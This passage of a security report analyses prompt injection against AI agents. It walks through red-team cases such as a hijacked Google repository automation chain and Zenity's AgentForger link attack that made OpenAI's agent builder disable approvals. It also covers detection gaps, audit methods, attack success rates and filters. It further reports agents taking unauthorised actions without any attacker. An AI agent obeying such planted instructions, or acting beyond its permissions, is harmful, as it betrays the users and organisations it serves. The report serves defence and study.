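The privileged agent probably had more freedom than its maintainers intended. Its settings didn't restrict its tools, so it could run commands and reach the job's access token. The token could not change code, but it could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels. Lisichkin describes how an attacker could use these permissions to make it look as if a maintainer had asked for an automated review of a malicious pull request and the reviewer had approved the code. A person would still have to merge the pull request. Google gave this as its reason for not paying a reward, but it credited the finding and hardened the repository.

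Within days of the first finding, Google added two more automations with the same weakness. One analysed issues from the public and posted as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue whenever a collaborator commented with a certain command. This time the agent could also bypass the restrictions on which commands it could run, which is a conventional software flaw. According to Lisichkin, an attacker who opened an issue could have stolen adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to Google Cloud. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June 2026, the affected workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google considered the impact smaller than it looked, because code goes through a further internal review before it reaches the codebase.

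Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. That seems a little generous, because the first attack ran in a laboratory copy and Costello had shown ServiceNow's agents passing on planted instructions in 2025. But the connection between agents was harder to find in the Google case. ServiceNow had a feature for connecting agents, which an administrator could find in the settings. At Google, the connection consisted of an account's status and a rule about comments, and neither setting mentioned the other agent.

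### AgentForger

An attacker who can create a badly configured agent through an employee's account may not need to find an existing one. Employees build OpenAI's Workspace Agents by describing what they want in a chat. The agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write or change something require human approval by default, but the agent's author can change this setting.

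Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a link to ChatGPT's own website whose address contained instructions for the agent builder. When a logged-in employee clicked it, the page submitted the instructions automatically. The builder then created an agent, attached services the employee had already connected, turned off approval for Outlook actions, set a schedule, published the agent and ran it. The employee only had to click the link, but they needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service for the attack to work.

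In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the new agent checked the employee's mailbox every five minutes for instructions from the attacker. The researchers emailed it a series of tasks. It mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a password in Slack, and used the employee's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

The automatic submission exploited a common web flaw called cross-site request forgery, in which a link or an outside page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Websites have long had defences against it, such as requiring proof that a request came from the site's own page. The steps that followed misused the employee's existing permissions. The employee was allowed to create agents, attach those services and change the approval setting, and the builder did all of this on the employee's behalf.

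Zenity reported the problem on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the risky part of the web address and that there was no sign of abuse.

Removing it closed that route, but Zenity identified a second cause. The conversation used to build an agent could also switch off the agent's safeguards. As long as that remains possible, an attacker who gets text into the builder by another route could achieve the same result. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a person to change approval settings on a separate page, outside the conversation.

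### How outsiders' text gains authority

Chat builders and privileged automations are supposed to follow their users' instructions. ChatGPT's agent builder received the attacker's instructions as the employee's own message, and Google's privileged automation would have received them as a collaborator's comment. Even a model that never obeyed untrusted text would have mistaken them for legitimate instructions, because the surrounding software had already presented them as coming from someone trusted. Training models to resist planted instructions therefore does little to protect the second agent in such a chain.

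Text can gain authority inside a single agent as well. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on agents that save notes for later use. When these agents merge their notes, they can keep a claim but lose the record of how trustworthy its source was. In one study cited in the review, this "authority collapse" occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

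If the payroll company's agent kept such notes, it might save a customer's false claim, made in a ticket, that the fraud team had moved to a new queue. The claim could have no effect for a month, until an authorised manager asked the agent to tidy up the routing rules. The agent would then find the new queue in its notes and edit the rule, perhaps weeks after the ticket was closed.

Such delays also make it harder to clean up after an attack. Rejecting a malicious pull request would not undo what a privileged agent had already done because of it, and fixing the link would not by itself have let OpenAI remove an agent that somebody had already created. A company that has been attacked has to find everything that the first call set up, including rules, roles, schedules and saved notes.

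All of these cases come from researchers, and attacks like them still seem to be rare in practice. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reviewed 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, 76 used prompt injection, and 27 of those changed a system without authorisation. Of 72 real-world incidents, only 2 involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker, and most of the harm came from agents' own decisions. A company therefore has reason to watch for lasting changes even if it doesn't expect an attack, because a routing rule that an agent edits by mistake will misdirect tickets for as long as one that an attacker changed.

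## Why scanners, filters and activity logs miss these actions

A company that wants to catch a wrongly closed ticket or a wrongly edited routing rule will probably start with its existing security tools. Each tool looks for something specific, such as an outdated program or an unfamiliar login. The tools have nothing of that kind to find when the payroll company's triage agent wrongly closes ticket 4790, the report of unpaid salaries.

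### What each tool looks for

A vulnerability scanner lists a company's software and checks it against lists of known flaws, above all the public CVE list. This works when a flaw belongs to particular versions of a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) likewise require every record to name at least one affected product. The payroll company's problem lies in its combination of a public web form, a model and a service account with broad permissions, which nobody sells as a product and which has no version number. If every part were up to date, the scanner would find nothing wrong. A scanner can still find ordinary flaws that make misuse worse, such as the bug in the retired database connector in TrendAI's experiment, if they have been added to a list.

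Static code analysis examines a program's source code without running it. To find SQL injection, an analyser marks text from a web form as untrusted, follows it through the program, and raises a warning if it can reach a function that runs database commands without first passing a safety check. This assumes that the code determines where the text can go and what it can do there. In the triage agent, code puts the ticket into the prompt and sends the tool call to the ticketing system, but the model generates the call, and no line of code specifies which wording produces which call. The analyser will miss the problem if it treats the model's output as safe, but if it treats the output as untrusted, it will raise a warning about every tool the agent has, whether or not anyone could misuse it.

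Even the route input takes to the model can be hard to trace. Fendley and colleagues note that ARGUS, an earlier analyser for GitHub workflows, ignores the conditions between a workflow's steps and doesn't examine the agent's own code, which assembles the prompt. In one workflow they studied, a single path crossed several code repositories and had conditions written in three languages.

A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that contain recognisably hostile strings, such as fragments of database commands. According to TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, the planted texts in its experiments contained no such strings. They were valid text submitted through the normal form, and were harmful only because an agent would read them. TrendAI also advises against blocklisting known planted texts, because attackers can paraphrase them endlessly. Classifiers that judge a text's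 meaning can catch more of these attacks, but sufficiently new wording will still get through.

Endpoint detection software runs on a company's laptops and servers and watches for signs such as unfamiliar programs or suspicious files. This works when an attacker has to run or store something on a machine. But when the agent closes ticket 4790, the dispatcher, which may have been running for months, just sends one more request to the ticketing system. If the company rents that system as an online service, the record changes on the vendor's computers, where the company has no endpoint software. Endpoint software has a better chance against agents that can run commands, and it might have noticed the extra program that Cline's unauthorised release installed on users' computers.

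Role-based access control gives each account a role, and each role a set of permitted operations. It blocks all other operations, and repeated refusals can alert the company to an intruder. But the triage agent has permission to close tickets, so closing them triggers no refusal. TrendAI adds that access control doesn't restrict the content of a permitted change, so an agent allowed to update a column can fill it with encrypted text. Access control still limits the damage, because an agent without permission to edit routing rules can't change them.

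An audit log records which account did what, and when. Investigators and monitoring software search it for unusual behaviour, such as an employee's account logging in from another country or a clerk downloading the whole customer list at three in the morning. The triage agent works at all hours and closes tickets every day, so a log entry showing that it closed a ticket would not look unusual.

### Two closures in the same log

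Suppose the triage agent closes two tickets one morning. It correctly closes ticket 4803 because the same customer has already reported the same fault in ticket 4798. Sixteen minutes later, the text of ticket 4815 leads it to close ticket 4790. The audit log might contain these entries:

| Field | Proper closure | Wrongful closure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42 | 10:58 |
| Account | triage-agent | triage-agent |
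| Operation | close_ticket | close_ticket |
| Ticket | 4803 | 4790 |
| Reason | duplicate | duplicate |
| Result | success | success |

Only the times and ticket numbers differ. The log lacks the information that would distinguish the two closures:

- **The text that prompted the call.** Ticket 4803 started the run that closed it, while ticket 4815 started the run that closed ticket 4790.
- **The author of that text.** The customer who wrote ticket 4803 also owned the ticket that the agent closed. The author of ticket 4815 had no connection with the customer whose salaries had not gone out.
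- **The state before and after.** Ticket 4803 went from open at priority 3 to closed, and ticket 4798 remained open for the same fault. Ticket 4790 went from open at priority 1 to closed, and no other open ticket mentioned the unpaid salaries.

The ticketing system can't log the text or its author, because the agent's request contains neither. The company would have to record them in the dispatcher, which handles both the model's input and its tool calls. A ticket's previous state is easier to record, since the ticketing system has the old priority and status when it changes them.

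The log format that He and Yu propose would fill some of these gaps. Each entry for a change contains the old and new state and can refer to the task or workflow that caused it. The entry for ticket 4790 could therefore point to the run that ticket 4815 started, but not to the passage that influenced the model. The entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the ticket's text instead of the text itself, which helps keep planted text away from any model that reviews the logs. He and Yu made 50 injection attempts against each configuration of their format, and none succeeded.

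The format also uses signatures and linked fingerprints to expose tampering, and it revealed all 500 alterations that He and Yu tried. They caution that the log shows what the recording software observed and that nobody has changed the entries since, but that an attacker who controlled the software could still sign false entries. A signature also can't show that a change was justified, so the company could have an accurate, tamper-evident record of ticket 4790's closure even though the closure was wrongful.

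### The JAW study

Detection is still possible. A company can look for vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, as Fendley and colleagues did on a large scale in a May 2026 study. Their tool, JAW, audits automations on GitHub Actions and n8n in three steps.

JAW begins by checking whether an outsider can get the model to run at all. It turns the workflow into a graph, in which moving from one step to the next may depend on a condition, such as a comment starting with a particular word. JAW follows paths from events that an outsider can cause to points where an agent runs, and it collects the conditions along each one. For a path with conditions *γ*₁ to *γ*ₙ, all of them must hold together:

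Φ = *γ*₁ ∧ *γ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *γ*ₙ

A program called a solver then looks for outsider-controlled values that make Φ true. The path is feasible if such values exist and infeasible if the conditions rule them out. JAW marks a path as unknown when the path depends on code it can't analyse. The payroll company would need little analysis here, because every new ticket starts the triage agent.

JAW next traces the outsider's text into the prompt. It runs the workflow with a harmless marker in each field an outsider can fill in, much as AIOpsShield does with telemetry, and follows the markers through each script. It then intercepts the request to the model to see which fields reach it, whether the software shortens or alters them on the way, and whether the prompt labels them as untrusted.

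The last step lists what the agent can do. JAW collects the tool schemas from the intercepted request, but other code may block particular commands or files. JAW therefore replaces the model's answer with its own test calls and sends them through the agent's normal dispatcher to see which ones work. The model isn't involved in this step, so the result doesn't depend on how well it resists planted text. At the payroll company, such a test would show that the agent can close any customer's ticket, whichever ticket started the run.

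Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 n8n templates, which are ready-made workflows that users can copy. JAW tried to exploit each opening it found, and succeeded with 4,174 of the GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of the templates (0.09%).

The researchers ran these tests in private copies with fake credentials. They counted an attack as successful only if it had a concrete effect, such as a fake secret appearing where an outsider could read it, a change in a database, or a request arriving at a server they controlled. A language model sometimes helped decode the output, but it never decided whether an attack had succeeded. The figures therefore count workflows where the action took effect in the copy, which is stronger evidence than a model's attempt to act.

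The percentages are harder to interpret. The GitHub sample included workflows from any active repository that had them, and many presumably contain no AI agent. If so, the share among workflows that do contain one must be higher than 3.7%, perhaps much higher. The 4,174 cases involve 15 widely used GitHub Actions (ready-made components), and a weakness in one can expose every project that uses it, so the cases are not all separate flaws. The low figure for n8n is a poor guide to private workflows, because companies often adapt templates and connect them to their own systems.

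The attacks mainly stole credentials, so the study isn't direct evidence about wrongly closed tickets. But the payroll company could use the same method to test for them. It could copy its help desk, invent two customers, and check whether a ticket from one can close a ticket from the other. A successful attack would prove that the opening exists, but a failed one wouldn't rule it out, because another wording might work. Either way, the map of paths and tools would remain useful, at least until somebody changed the workflow.

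Cost seems unlikely to stop a company from doing this. In the study, finding the paths took an average of 52 seconds per workflow. Tracing the text and testing the tools took about eight minutes and cost $0.62 in model fees.

JAW could miss chains of agents like the one in Google's repository. It assumes that the attacker is not a project collaborator, so it might not treat a comment from a collaborator's account, such as adk-bot's, as something an outsider could cause.

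### Detecting an action as it happens

To detect when someone is currently exploiting a weakness, which an audit can't do, TrendAI recommends that companies log every tool call with its full input and output, the content that triggered it, and the time. A database's own log isn't enough because it doesn't include the ticket that led to the command. TrendAI warns companies not to assume that their MCP servers record all of this, since they may have to configure logging or add a proxy that records the calls.

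With this log, an investigator could find the text of ticket 4815 and look up who submitted it. But the log wouldn't trigger an alert by itself, so somebody would have to suspect the closure first, perhaps after the customer phoned.

TrendAI suggests putting decoy records in sensitive tables, such as a customer who doesn't exist or an API key that opens nothing, to raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. No legitimate task should involve these records, so any access by an agent is suspicious, whatever wording led to it. In the experiment that encrypted customers' email addresses, the agent would have encrypted the fake customer's address too and set off the alarm.

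Decoys are harder to use at a help desk. The triage agent reads similar tickets to look for duplicates, so it would eventually read a decoy ticket during normal work and set off the alarm. The company could limit the alarm to changes, but an attacker who wants to close ticket 4790 has no reason to change a decoy.

TrendAI also recommends fixed alarm rules. It prefers these to software that learns an agent's usual behaviour, because language models vary so much from run to run that harmless differences cause false alarms. Its examples raise an alarm when:

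- an agent whose job doesn't include changing the database's structure does so, for instance by altering or deleting a table;
- an agent queries a table outside its defined set;
- an agent's query ends a transaction and then writes to the database, as in the attack on the read-only connector;
- an agent makes more tool calls in one task than a set limit allows.

These methods would do much better against the encryption attack than against a single false closure:

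| Method | Every customer's email address encrypted | Ticket 4790 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | Evidence, but no alarm | Evidence, but no alarm |
| Decoy record | Alarm | No alarm |
| Rule on database structure | Alarm | No alarm |
| Rule on other tables | Alarm, if the agent's set excludes the customer table | No alarm |
| Rule on transactions | Probably no alarm | No alarm |
| Limit on tool calls | Depends on the limit | No alarm |

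None of them would raise an alarm about ticket 4790, because the agent used one permitted tool once, on the kind of record it is supposed to change. To catch that closure, the company needs a rule that uses the information missing from its audit log. For example, the rule could raise an alarm whenever a run that started with one customer's ticket closes another customer's ticket. An employee could then reopen ticket 4790 within minutes.

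This rule would also raise false alarms. If 40 customers reported the same fault and the agent merged their tickets into one, the rule could flag 39 legitimate closures. The company could limit the rule to priority 1 tickets, since an agent should rarely close one before an engineer has seen it. The rule also requires knowing who wrote each ticket, but anyone can type another customer's email address into a public form. It wouldn't help if planted text led the agent to leave ticket 4790 open but write a falsely reassuring summary.

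A supervisor could also read a random sample of closed tickets. This is a good way to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but it would probably miss a single closure caused by an attacker. If the agent closes 200 tickets a day and the supervisor reads 10, each closure has a 5% chance of review.

### How CVE, OWASP and MITRE classify these findings

Some findings of this kind do get a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record on its *Common Weakness Enumeration* page. The record specifies the affected versions, so a scanner can look for the flaw and customers can fix it by updating. By November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 CVE records under the same type of weakness.

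The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability broadly enough to cover misuse of valid permissions. The definition includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. The organisations that assign CVE numbers, many of them vendors, cannot refuse one solely because a product uses AI, and they should assign one if they can't reach a clear decision.

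Under the rules, a default setting normally counts as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. The organisation that assigns vulnerability numbers may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A well-documented change to the defaults by an authorised user normally doesn't count.

ServiceNow's agent discovery seems to fit the description of a surprising default, because few administrators knew about the components behind it. ServiceNow updated its documentation, which moved the feature closer to the exception but did not make it safer. Vendors often get to decide first whether to assign a number, but if one declines to do so for a publicly known problem, a higher body in the programme must make its own decision.

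The payroll company almost certainly wouldn't get a CVE number for its help desk, because it chose the set-up itself and the CVE rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. The rules also advise against treating a way around an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, so wording that gets past a prompt injection filter wouldn't normally qualify by itself.

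A CVE number could be assigned to the model or to the software around it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* favours the software. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, show that its AI working group took a similar view, finding that most problems arise in applications of models. Assigning the number to the software makes sense for ticket 4790, because the missing check belongs in the company's own software.

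CVE covers individual flaws, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, covers the types of mistake behind them. In CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, at least three entries could apply to ticket 4790: prompt injection, missing authorisation, and running with unnecessary privileges, also listed as "Excessive Agency". The prompt injection entry attributes the weakness to how a product constructs its prompts. That could lead developers to think a better prompt would remove it, which David C's argument for the NCSC gives good reason to doubt. According to CWE, it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

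OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks broad risks for language model applications. Its 2026 list puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says it tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the experts' judgement and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency.

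OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, although it found relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking therefore seems to reflect experts' fears more than past incidents. Excessive permissions cause harm even without an attacker, so the incident data probably support reducing an agent's permissions more strongly than they support any particular defence against planted text.

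OWASP (2025) also released a separate list for AI agents. Brownpipe's *Nova classificação de vulnerabilidades expõe riscos de segurança em agentes de IA* gives the list's first three categories as goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. The closure of ticket 4790 arguably involves all three, so two companies could easily file the same attack under different categories.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes what attackers do. An October 2025 release renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The new name suits ticket 4790 much better, because nobody compromised the tool that closed it. The release also added an entry for triggered prompt injection. Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, counts 14 additions from their collaboration.

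ATLAS gives investigators a shared vocabulary for describing an attack, but they have to notice it first. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to defences through the digital objects they affect, such as files and accounts. The D3FEND entry for at least one of the new agent techniques, *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, lists no such objects yet and includes a request for contributions.

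## How often models obey planted instructions and what text filters add

The payroll company would rather prevent a wrongful closure than look for it afterwards. Without changing the agent's permissions, it could choose a model that rarely obeys planted instructions, or screen each ticket before the model reads it. Both measures help, but the published success rates depend heavily on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts allowed in the test.

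### A comparison of 27 models

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models with access to tools. Planted instructions presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. None of these attempts took effect, because the tools ran in a sandbox. In a real company, a later control such as ScopeGate, the policy check the paper proposes, might have blocked the call.

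The paper gives no paired confidence intervals for the two averages, so it is hard to know how much the gap depends on which models were in each group. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time, while GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagships did much worse than their group's average, so a company needs the figure for its own model.

Cheaper models were also more vulnerable within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.0% against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. This matters for help desks, which have a reason to use a cheap model when they process thousands of tickets.

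The wording of the planted request could matter even more. Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised action in 2.7% of trials when the request was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed to be part of the task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from 0% to 57.1%. Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish instead fell from 24.0% to 4.0%, and Mellafe Zuvic does not establish why. Still, a company that tests its triage agent only with crude requests could easily conclude that it is much safer than it is.

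### Results from the late-2026 system cards

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, which people devised in public competitions. The attacks are meant to make agents do things like leak data, delete it or send money. They are fixed, so the attacker can try several but can't adapt them to the model's responses.

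Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies is only approximate because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its specific protections against prompt injection.

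Google's models are harder to assess. In June, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the labs' safety documents and found no published prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic's card gives an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest of any non-Anthropic model in its comparison.

The benchmark also changes. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic's report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer attacks probably explain most of the increase, so a company shouldn't compare scores from different editions.

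The most relevant part of the benchmark for a triage agent is tool use, where none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. But Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding tasks, a new, stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios.

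| Model and task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks | 15 | 8.5% chance |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks | 15 | 9.2% chance |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger Shade | 200 | Success in 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer by its screen | Shade | 200 | Success in 2 of 14 scenarios |

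All of these successes happened in test environments. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test unusually favourable to the attacker, because real attackers don't know the target's set-up and could be detected each time they try. That is reasonable, but an attacker may be able to practise on a help-desk product that anyone can buy. Anthropic did not report a Shade test for tool use, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the perfect tool-use score would hold under one.

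The coding result covers two models, because when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger Shade test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The requests that passed the classifier may have contained attacks that were easier to resist, but a company that pays for a resistant model should still find out which model answers its requests. Security logs seem more likely than payroll tickets to trigger the switch.

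The test also showed that a cheaper model can be harder to attack. When both models used extended reasoning, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against the cheaper Sonnet 5. An earlier version of Shade had succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5.

Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, up from 96.23% for the previous model. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so a different kind of attacker might succeed more often.

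These figures no longer describe either company's newest model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card on 11 November.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The payroll company's web form accepts as many tickets as an attacker cares to write, so the rate for a single attempt can be misleading. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

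1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1% and the attacker files 100 tickets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, 100 attempts would give a 19% chance and 1,000 attempts an 88% chance.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they rarely are, and published results for several models show how large the error can be. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat.

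| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured figure is lower every time. One likely reason is that the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose one company in 100 always falls for a certain attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt at each company and still 1% after 100, because repeating the attack never works on the other 99. Attempts can also be so similar that a model that resists one will resist them all.

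Repetition can also help attackers more than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth. The chance of at least one success is then about 43%, compared with less than 10% if every attempt had a 1% chance. Attackers can learn this way from a help desk that tells customers what happened to their tickets.

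Many failed attempts are encouraging, but only for the set-up that people attacked. Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email agent running on Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. Yet attacks on the same model succeeded in 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen and the attacker had 200 attempts. The email agent's instructions also banned some kinds of action in response to emails, such as running commands or revealing credentials. A triage agent can't have a similar ban on closing tickets or changing priorities, because incoming tickets are supposed to lead to those actions.

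### What screening catches and what it costs

An input classifier is a program, often another language model, that reads incoming text and blocks any that seems to contain an attack. An output classifier checks what the model produces. In an October 2026 paper, Koutidis and colleagues tested both kinds on security logs using NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks. Their input classifier had to distinguish log entries that describe an attack from those that contain instructions for the model.

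The test used 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the toolkit, a language model asked to spot the attacks caught 50 of the 200, a recall of 25.0%. With the toolkit, the same model caught 189, or 94.5%, and wrongly blocked one ordinary line, a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. An ordinary line needs three model calls in a row to check the input, answer it and check the answer. At that speed, a machine handling one line at a time would process about 6,100 a day. This might be enough for a help desk, but a large company's logs can contain far more lines. The researchers ran everything on a single Apple computer, so better hardware would reduce the delay.

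They also tried two ways to save time:

- **A small model first.** It passed only suspicious requests to the full system. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%, because the small model let many attacks through.
- **Fixed rules first.** These looked for disguises such as invisible characters and encoded text. They caught all 50 disguised inputs with no false alarms and no model calls, and raised the full system's recall slightly, to 95.0%. They made almost no difference to the median time, because most traffic is harmless and still needs all three calls.

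The 94.5% figure is a weak guide to how well the filter would protect a triage agent. Of the 200 hostile inputs, 150 were prompts from general jailbreak collections, which people use to test whether a chatbot will help with harmful requests. The researchers placed these inside text that looked like log entries. The other 50 were altered versions of the same prompts. A request for harmful information stands out in a server log, unlike a false note saying that an engineer approved some unusual activity.

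False alarms would probably also be more common at a help desk, because tickets often contain legitimate requests and ordinary log lines seldom do. In this system, the main model never sees blocked text. If nobody else reviews it, an attacker could put a blatant instruction in a log entry so that the filter removes the evidence. Blocked tickets and alerts should therefore go to a person.

Filters can greatly reduce the number of successful attempts without making an attack impossible. Anthropic uses classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the stronger Shade test, the classifiers cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. An attacker would need more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice the attack if someone is watching.

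Anthropic got a better result in web browsing by adding a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded without these safeguards and none succeeded with both classifiers on. However, the attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7, not against the classifiers. A check on tool calls might also miss the closure of ticket 4790, since closing a supposed duplicate doesn't look dangerous.

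### Requests and evidence with no instruction to resist

A model that never obeyed planted instructions could still make unauthorised changes. In the case of the finance director's email, the outsider's request is ordinary, so neither training the model to resist planted instructions nor filtering text for hidden orders would help.

In Canale's simulation of alert triage, Gemini 4 resisted fixed planted instructions but sometimes accepted an invented innocent explanation.

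Models also make mistakes without any attacker. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Astra produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% when it had a policy on when to ask the user first. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 18.8% and 8.0%.

Koutidis and colleagues saw a similar problem in a live test. The right response to alerts about the misuse of a valid account was to disable the account, but the model four times proposed blocking an internet address instead. The model could choose only from a short list of permitted responses, but blocking an address was also on that list. None of the proposals took effect, because every action needed a person's approval.

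Better models and filters can make unauthorised actions much rarer, and a company has good reason to use both. But they can't guarantee that a stranger's ticket will never cause the automation to close someone else's. Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, though he acknowledges great progress in specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said that it may never be fully solved. Despite the 6,000 failed attempts on the email agent, Willison advises against deploying any system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

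## Checking each proposed call against a fixed policy

Ticket 4790 stays open until the dispatcher sends the request to close it, whatever led the triage agent to propose that. Before then, code in the dispatcher can check the proposed call against rules the company wrote in advance and refuse to run it if it breaks them. The text of ticket 4815 may influence the model, but this code reads only the operation, its values and the relevant records, not that text. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authorisation should be decided at this point, because a credential issued at the start can't establish whether a particular call is legitimate.

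### Permitted tools and permitted calls

Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools a model can use. Per-call authorisation means deciding whether each proposed tool call may run, based on its actual values. The triage agent needs the closing tool because its job includes closing duplicates. With capability gating alone, it can therefore close ticket 4790 as well as ticket 4803, which is a real duplicate. Per-call authorisation can allow it to close 4803 but not 4790.

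*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. Text planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to an attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools has to allow both or block both.

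They also measured how much this matters by checking which of the attackers' calls a defence would permit across 609 attacks, whether or not an agent would make them. A list of the tools each task needed left 99 attacks open, while a list that also fixed the exact values left one. But the researchers derived the second list from the benchmark's solutions, which a company wouldn't have, and even then it permitted every necessary call in only 71 of 92 tasks.

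### What three frameworks check by default

In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents to see whether they compare a call's actual values with a policy before the tool runs. None of the three does this by default.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool exists, and usually that the values have the right form | Any policy on the values; human approval is an optional addition |
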